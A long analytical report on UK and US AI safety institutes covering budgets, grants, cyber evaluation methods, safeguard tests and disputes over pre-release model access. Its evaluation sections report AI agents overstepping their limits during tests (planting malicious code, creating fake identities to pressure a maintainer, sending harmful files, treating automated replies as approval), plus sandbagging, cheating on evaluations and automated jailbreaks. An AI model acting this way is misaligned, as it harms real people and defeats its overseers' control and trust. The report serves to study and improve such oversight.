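UK AISI has almost nine times as much money a year as its American counterpart, CAISI, which had $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Britain plans to spend more than that just on studying how AI will affect jobs and industry, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

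The New York Times puts total government backing for the British institute at £360 million. At £66 million a year, the institute would have received about £165 million in the two and a half years between its creation and the newspaper's report, so the £360 million presumably includes money promised for later years.

The extra £120 million is harder to compare. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the promise in October 2026, shortly before the Budget, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the same amount among the Budget's AI measures. Neither gives the period the money would cover. Spread over four years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by £30 million, to £96 million. If the institute received it all in one year, that year's budget would be £186 million.

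The institute may face more competition for specialists from the government. The same Budget set aside £165 million for a national AI biosecurity initiative, including £100 million for a laboratory. techUK, an industry association that had lobbied for more money for the institute, calls AI biosecurity "a very specific field". The laboratory will probably try to recruit some of the same people as the institute's chemical and biological team.

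British salaries are probably low because higher ones would be hard to justify beside those of other civil servants, rather than because the institute lacks money. As a rough estimate, if UK AISI has 100 technical staff on £105,000, the middle of the scale, and 100 others on the strategy lead's £54,415, they would cost about £19 million a year with pension contributions. That is less than a third of the £66 million budget. Even after payroll taxes, the institute could probably afford to pay every technical employee £100,000 more, which would cost £10 million. The top salary would then be £245,000, or about $330,000, which is still far from $2 million but might persuade some people to stay longer.

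Money is a more serious limit in the United States. The House science committee unanimously approved the bill that would give the centre $20 million a year, but committee approval doesn't itself provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI's existing budget. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

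### Paying researchers outside government

Grants let an institute use the skills of people who cannot or will not join the civil service. UK AISI's largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects, along with new partners who brought the total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. British taxpayers will pay less than £27 million because the partners provide some of the money, and researchers will spend their awards as the work proceeds.

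An earlier scheme funded research on systemic safety, meaning how society can withstand the risks of widely used AI. It offered up to £200,000 per project and made 20 awards in April 2025, so it cost at most £4 million. In November 2024 the institute launched a bounty for new evaluations and for software that helps models act as agents. The bounty adds to the institute's own capacity more directly than the research grants do, because the institute's testers can use the results.

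At the rough cost estimated above, £27 million would pay for about 110 technical staff for two years. But the institute would have trouble finding that many. Some of the grant recipients would probably never leave a university to work for the government. Academics can also work on a difficult problem for several years, while the institute's researchers have to interrupt their work when a company offers a new model for testing.

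Grants give the government better methods and a wider choice of people to hire or consult. But a minister cannot ask a grant recipient to test an unreleased model at short notice, and most recipients won't have the necessary access or clearance.

Grants also take up some of the time of the institute's own experts, who are scarce. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns against overstretching the institute's technical staff, whom it calls the institute's "most critical asset". It argues that the institute should concentrate on work that only it can do and should not become a research funder. The institute already funds some research, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that its funding and related programmes attracted thousands of proposals that year.

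The share of staff time this takes depends on who does the work. If two specialists each spent an hour on each of 2,000 proposals, the reading would take about two and a half working years. Supervising 60 projects for a year, at a day a month each, would take a little over three more. Together, these tasks would take less than 6% of the annual working time of 100 technical staff, but more than half that of ten alignment researchers.

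The institute has a separate team to reduce this burden. That team sets up and manages the schemes from beginning to end, according to another job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Grants Manager*. It can handle contracts, payments and deadlines, and outside reviewers can read many of the proposals. The risk of overstretching specialists therefore seems manageable at the present scale, provided that a few of them don't have to supervise every project in their field.

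Cavanaugh and Camilleri's own proposals would also add to the staff's workload. They want the institute to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and to set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure. Their suggestion that the institute work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, is more helpful because ARIA could take over much of the administration. The institute's researchers would still have to help choose the projects, since they know which questions they cannot yet answer with their own tests.

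## How do the institutes test AI models, and what have they found?

Institutes have to turn broad concerns, such as AI-assisted hacking, into tests with measurable results. UK AISI has described its cyber tests in enough detail to trace one from start to finish. Its tests of scientific knowledge, persuasion and safeguards follow a similar sequence.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, could break into a company's network without human help. The institute already had a set of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. But each task tests only a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines.

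The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. This estimate helps officials interpret the result, since few of them would know how hard a 32-step attack is.

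Human baselines, which record how long experts take to complete each task, are uncertain. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on just over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. Experts also work at different speeds. Few have attempted the longest tasks, so the baselines are weakest for the tasks that matter most in judging the newest models.

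The evaluators then gave the model tools and a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A language model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model worked within the token budget without human help.

A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the evaluators ran the test ten times. Mythos Preview took over the network in three runs and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The average distinguishes a model that fails near the end from one that hardly gets started.

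This test is fairly easy to score, because the model either controls the network at the end or does not. Written answers are harder to score. Evaluators often use another model to grade them, and then have to check that the grader is reliable.

Finally, the institute reports what it found. It works with developers on the weaknesses it discovers and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency, which advises businesses. It also published a summary of the Mythos test, with the caveat that nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result therefore applies to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

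Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, runs the tests. An evaluator supplies the tasks, the scaffold and a scoring rule. Inspect then gives the tasks to a model, connects the model to its tools, and records and scores the results. UK AISI released Inspect in April 2024 and has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for running agents in a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from other systems), and Inspect Scout, which helps evaluators analyse the records of long runs. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use the software.

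Shared software such as Inspect makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test, and saves a new institute from writing its own software. It doesn't help much with choosing which risks to test or designing tasks that represent them well, so an institute with Inspect but no specialists would still have few tests to run.

### What ten runs can show

In May 2026 UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over the same network in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the April version. Ten runs of each are too few to establish that the newer version was better. The exact 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the result, is about 7% to 65% for the April version and about 26% to 88% for the newer one, so the two ranges overlap considerably.

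Fisher's exact test compares the two versions directly. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur by chance about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%.

If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need more than 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Computing costs should not prevent this. In a later test of an OpenAI model, a typical run used 73 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 42 runs of each version, at 100 million tokens per run, would cost about $19,000 in total. Mythos Preview may be more expensive to run, but the total would still be small for an institute with £66 million a year. Staff time is probably scarcer, because people have to check long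 runs for faults and work out what the model did.

Other results suggest that the newer version of Mythos Preview really was better. It completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial site, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed it before, and the April version had become stuck in the site's ordinary office systems.

### Knowledge questions

The quickest kind of test gives a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers automatically. An institute can repeat it cheaply whenever a new model appears. By December 2025 the best models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

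A high score on knowledge questions is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A model can correctly answer questions about a laboratory procedure without being able to guide a beginner through it, and much of what an experienced scientist knows is hard to test in writing. The test also can't distinguish between models that answer almost every question correctly. Knowledge questions are therefore best used to decide which models need longer testing.

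### Trials with human participants

A trial with people measures how much a model helps them. In the usual design, researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without the model and compare how well the groups do. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated. DSIT reports that models have helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

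Laboratory trials need space, supervision and often weeks of participants' time, and developers may release a better model before a trial ends. Researchers also cannot ask novices to make a weapon, so they substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. People can disagree about how similar the tasks are.

UK AISI's online study of how conversational AI persuades people had more than 76,000 participants and appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. It examined whether a model can change someone's mind and which features of the model and its use make it more persuasive.

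The study needed so many participants because a single conversation usually changes opinions only slightly. Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 30 (an invented figure). Comparing 100 people who talked to a model with 100 who didn't gives a margin of error of about 8 points. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 1.2 points. The smaller study would probably miss a 2-point shift, which could still affect a close election if it lasted and reached enough voters.

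The effect may be smaller in ordinary life, however, because voters can stop reading, while people in an experiment have agreed to read what the model writes. UK AISI has also studied how voters use chatbots to find political information. In April 2026 it reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects how much a model flatters or agrees with the user.

### Long tasks for AI agents

Agent tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, have produced the clearest evidence of rapid improvement. According to DSIT's summary, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. They completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time in 2025, compared with under 5% two years earlier. No model could do the institute's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

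Small differences between leading models' scores mean much less. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The second score is more than four points below the figure UK AISI had published for Mythos Preview earlier in April, so a lead of less than three points is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking.

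To measure progress over a longer period, UK AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would take. Evaluators calculate the horizon from the model's success rates on short and long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes on the institute's cyber tasks.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to almost six-fold. The later estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5 months. METR's separate results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

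Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but the institute couldn't tell by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the institute couldn't find the task length at which it would start to fail.

UK AISI therefore spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger defences. In the institute's earlier simulations, the designers had deliberately left a way in. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that they didn't do so in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a weakness they didn't know about. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

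On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two AI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected the simulation to remain unsolved for much longer.

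| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
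| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

A small sample is enough here because the difference is so large. If the two models were equally good, such a complete separation between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra would occur by chance only about once in 6,000 times, even if the institute had run GPT-5.6 Sol only five times. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

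The result's implications for real companies are less clear. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test favoured the attacker. The network had automated protection but no security team, and some standard Windows defences were off. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The test therefore shows only what the models could do after gaining a foothold.

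Real networks can also have careless users and neglected old equipment, which Zero Energy lacked. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulation may be more secure than many live networks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

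### Open-weight and Chinese models

Nobody can restrict who uses an open-weight model after its release, so a government needs to know how soon open models will match the closed ones it has tested.

In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. By December the NCSC was citing 4 to 6 months, based on the institute's work. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a gap of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open-weight models can.

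The gap gives officials a rough deadline. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card in September 2026, so the latest estimate suggests that a comparable open model would appear between January and March 2027. Haigh is more cautious and expects one sometime in 2027. The gap could change if developers of open models speed up, slow down or stop releasing their best work.

The American centre has assessed GLM-5.2, and in July 2026 it tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, jointly with UK AISI. In their preliminary results, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

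This finding suits the American government, which wants American companies to lead, but it is consistent with what UK AISI found about other open models. It is also weak evidence of how dangerous Kimi K3 is, because a model can trail the leaders and still be very capable. In July, UK AISI estimated that an open model as good at cyber-attacks as the April version of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026.

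### Safeguard tests

Safeguard tests measure how hard a model's safeguards are to bypass. Red-teamers look for a "universal jailbreak", a method of bypassing them that doesn't have to be reinvented for each forbidden request.

One measure of a model's safeguards is how long skilled red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. DSIT reports that this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that UK AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, and that protection varied widely between companies.

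A 40-fold increase, from ten minutes to almost seven hours, would deter a casual user but probably not a determined group. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, and others can then use it without repeating the work until the developer fixes the weakness. The time needed to find one also depends on the attacker's tools. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time human red-teamers need may overstate how well a model is protected.

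These tests are especially useful to developers because a weakness in a safeguard is often easier to fix than a dangerous ability. Beaumont reports that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025. A separate exercise on AI agents with Grey Swan, a security company, found 62,000 vulnerabilities. That total is hard to interpret because it depends on whether testers count similar attacks as one vulnerability or several.

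Open-weight models need different protection, because users can remove filters and retrain the model. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this method worked well for open-weight protein models and left other abilities largely intact, but that later training might undo the protection.

### How the test budget changes the result

A model often does better when evaluators let it use more compute, because it can try another approach after the first one fails. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons, up to 50 million on its harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the 2.5 million token limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

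The institute keeps the low token limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate their time horizons. But results under this limit understate what the newest models can do. Mythos Preview's performance on The Last Ones was still improving at 100 million tokens.

UK AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* found that the limit on test-time compute also affects how quickly frontier models appear to improve. Recent models make better use of large amounts of compute than older ones, so a low limit hides more of their ability and can make progress look slower than it is.

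A test result is thus a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and it should always be reported with the budget used to get it. A hostile state could spend far more on one attack than an institute spends on one run, and could have experts guide the model. Institutes can still avoid wasting compute by using optstop, software released by UK AISI that continues a test while the result is uncertain and stops when further runs would add little.

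### The runs of July 2026

By December 2025 the institute had found only early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, and no model it tested had shown spontaneous harmful behaviour. Seven months later, agents in one of its tests targeted real people on the internet.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models while the institute was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. The comparison used seven models in 122 runs, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to accept the code.

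The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. But agents also sent harmful files to real people and left instructions where other AI systems might find them. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind.

The agents did all this to try to complete the assigned task. The institute had allowed internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber filters switched off to measure the models' full ability. The instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack, but OpenAI notes that they did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. Scientific American adds that no agent broke out of its sandbox. None needed to, because the institute had already connected them to the internet.

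In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear solvable only if the agent exceeded its limits. The error explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their limits in some runs with correct instructions. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical report's statement that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The risk to the maintainer was the same either way, but an agent that mistook him for part of the exercise would need a different remedy from one that recognised he was real.

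Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the Fisher test's p-value of about 0.02 implies. The test assumes that runs do not affect one another, but later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped all the runs within an hour. The three-day delay was the institute's own failure, because it had no system for watching this test as it ran. The institute admits that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has since begun to add live monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that agents can solve each task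 as intended.

AI companies have had similar accidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a company test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during the company's own tests. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities by encouraging models to use them, often with the safeguards off, so containment must be strong enough to hold a model that uses them. UK AISI turned off internet access for Zero Energy. This protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools.

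### The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra

The institute also designed a new test using what it had learned from earlier incidents. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI placed the model in a simulated internet to see whether it would attack targets outside its assigned task. The evaluators looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. They ran the test with the model's cyber filters switched off, and no live systems were at risk.

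UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. Even after the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, the model occasionally completed an attack.

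GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. Asking makes a model safer only if someone is there to refuse, and here an automated reply told the model to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The evaluators created a situation that might provoke the behaviour, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it, so the 29.2% figure doesn't mean that the model would do this in almost a third of ordinary tasks. Part of the increase over GPT-5.6 Sol may reflect skill, because the figure counts only completed attacks and a more skilled model completes more of the attacks it starts. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole increase, however, because the institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often in general.

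### What the tests can miss

UK AISI considered the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of the GPT-6 Astra test. A model that detects a simulation may behave better than usual because it is being watched, or worse because nothing it does will hurt anyone. Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the operators and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research.

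A model that is aware of being tested might also perform below its true level, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has evaluated ten methods of detecting this. Cheating has the opposite effect, because a model that finds an unintended shortcut gets credit for a skill it didn't use. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right.

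Limited time before a release makes this harder. Zero Energy took five months to build, and few developers are likely to delay a release for that long, so an institute has to test a new model mostly with tests it has already prepared. A typical run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy lasted almost two days, not counting the time needed to examine the record. The developer may also keep changing the model. UK AISI had already published its first results for Mythos Preview when it received the stronger version.

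Even an excellent test result cannot prove that a model is safe. If a model behaves well in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise states that the absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

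More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the situations tested. UK AISI says that finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models is an urgent and unsolved problem. It could test GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks because Mythos 5 had attempted one in July. Before then, the institute had not expected an agent to go so far.

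## How do the institutes get access to models, and what if it is refused?

OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Neither the British nor the American institute can compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its newest model from British testers, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold other models.

### What each kind of access reveals

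A tester may have access to a model's public interface, an early version, a version without safeguards, the developer's internal documents or the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released model behaves, and whether users can get round its safeguards | What it could do without safeguards |
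| Early version | Dangerous abilities and weaknesses, while the developer can still fix them | Whether customers will get the same version |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to bypass |
| Internal documents | How the developer trained and tested the model | Whether the documents are complete and correct |
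| Model weights | How retraining changes the model, and what happens inside it as it works | How the developer trained it |

Institutes can test a model through its public interface without permission, and can learn a good deal this way. In May 2024 UK AISI published results for five models that were already public. Some had PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and basic jailbreaks worked on all five, according to City AM's *UK's AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco*. But such results come too late to affect a model's release, and when a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it.

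An institute needs access to a model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose a model without safeguards would complete a certain cyberattack in 60% of attempts, and its safeguards block 99% of attempts (both figures are invented). A tester with only the public version can expect 3 successes in 500 attempts, and might conclude that the model is bad at hacking. Ten attempts without the safeguards would almost certainly correct that mistake. But testing only the unprotected version would overstate the danger from ordinary users.

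Internal documents can help explain a test result, for example by showing that the developer trained the model on similar questions. They can also reveal tests that the developer ran but never published. Because the developer wrote the documents, a tester should check their claims against the model where possible.

Institutes already have the weights of open-weight models. Companies guard the weights of closed models closely because a thief could copy the whole product, and an institute that held them would need equally good security. A developer can instead make its model available in a secure government facility. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The agency can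 therefore test the models with questions that it could never type into a public chatbot. The agency and Anthropic also developed filters that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are learning the method.

### Voluntary agreements

The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the British institute, but it worked badly at first. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the committee's chair called on the next government to name the companies responsible. Naming them would have been a mild penalty, but a good reputation is much of what a company gains from taking part.

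Access then improved. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The American centre has arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Developers promise to let an institute evaluate their advanced models, usually before release. No law backs the promise, so developers still decide which model to submit, in which version and how early. Henry de Zoete, who leads UK AISI, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute's relationships with companies let it test "a range of models" that represent jumps in capability (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). That range may not include the model ministers most want to know about.

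UK AISI can publish quickly. It released its results for Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, as Farrell (2026) notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. But it has to keep a company's goodwill to test that company's next model. In the United States, the White House can also influence publication. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the American centre to pause publication of its evaluation reports.

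### How Britain lost and regained access

The US government first restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models by law in June 2026, when it used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, and UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in late July.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. The institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

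UK AISI confirmed in its September letter that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, gives no reason for the restriction.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, both unnamed. Mint adds that the request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. The official said the same policy had applied to "every new frontier model". Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks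 earlier. That is consistent with the official's statement if US agencies had already finished reviewing the model.

Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment. But enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that when the company launched Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This suggests that Washington had some influence over who received the model, though it doesn't prove that officials had singled out the British institute. The British government said publicly only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

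The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Reuters, 2026) says that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to questions. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had been working with the US government and the companies "to retain access" to powerful models before release. He confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan avoided confirming it by saying "retain".

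Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The loss of access to Mythos 5.1 lasted longer. Anthropic had launched that model 41 days before Narayan spoke, and nothing in his speech showed that UK AISI had received it. The only model he named was Google's, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The institute did publish results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

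Narayan credited King Charles's gathering of AI developers in Scotland with helping secure the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying, but in both accounts Britain relied on persuasion. Asked how long the arrangement would last, the minister said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

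### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can require providers to supply documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can access the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code.

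The Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access, supplying misleading information, or breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than Illinois's $3 million.

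These powers apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so the office would have had weak grounds for demanding access to it. The Act also gives companies until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

By early December the enforcement powers were only four months old, and the office had no real record of using them against an unwilling company. This is weak evidence that the office is timid, because a contested case could easily take longer than four months. The office may begin with a structured dialogue, the Commission must let a company respond before fining it, and the company can then challenge the fine in court. A developer might release several new models during such a case.

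Staffing could slow the office further. Farrell reported in April that its technology specialists worked on contracts renewed yearly for at most six years in total. The office had advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and still hadn't filled the post. Farrell wants the EU to copy Britain's special pay and hiring arrangements and to give the office's experts direct access to the Commission's leaders.

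### The American order and the expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society, an American non-profit that studies relations with Asia, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China: the officials who know most about testing models are often not the ones with power over their release. The American centre has more expertise in evaluating frontier models than any other part of the government, but it is not a licensing body. The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director have more political weight and deep knowledge of cyber-attacks, but neither was set up to evaluate frontier models. China has several ministries with an interest in AI but no body with clear authority to evaluate models.

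In the British case, a White House cyber office reportedly decided what UK AISI could see, although the American officials who had tested models jointly with the institute worked elsewhere. The people who control access may not know how a delay would affect the testers, while officials who do know may have no authority to prevent it.

As the Asia Society describes it, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 has national security agencies work with the American centre on a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. A model that meets the benchmark's threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The government encourages its developer to provide up to 30 days' access before release, so that officials can judge the model's effect on national security.

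The benchmark is secret because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies can do and what they fear. But many developers could not run a classified benchmark themselves, so the government may need access to a model before it can tell whether to request it. Thirty days would also be too short to build a new test as demanding as Zero Energy.

The order also covers only part of the problem, because a process built around hacking could miss a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that evades its operators' control. Participation is voluntary, and some companies dislike the idea of a classified evaluation. Other critics fear that the review will become a licensing system in practice, because a company may not feel free to refuse the agencies that regulate its exports. That fear is reasonable. If the September reports are accurate, an informal White House request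 was enough to change what companies shared with an ally.

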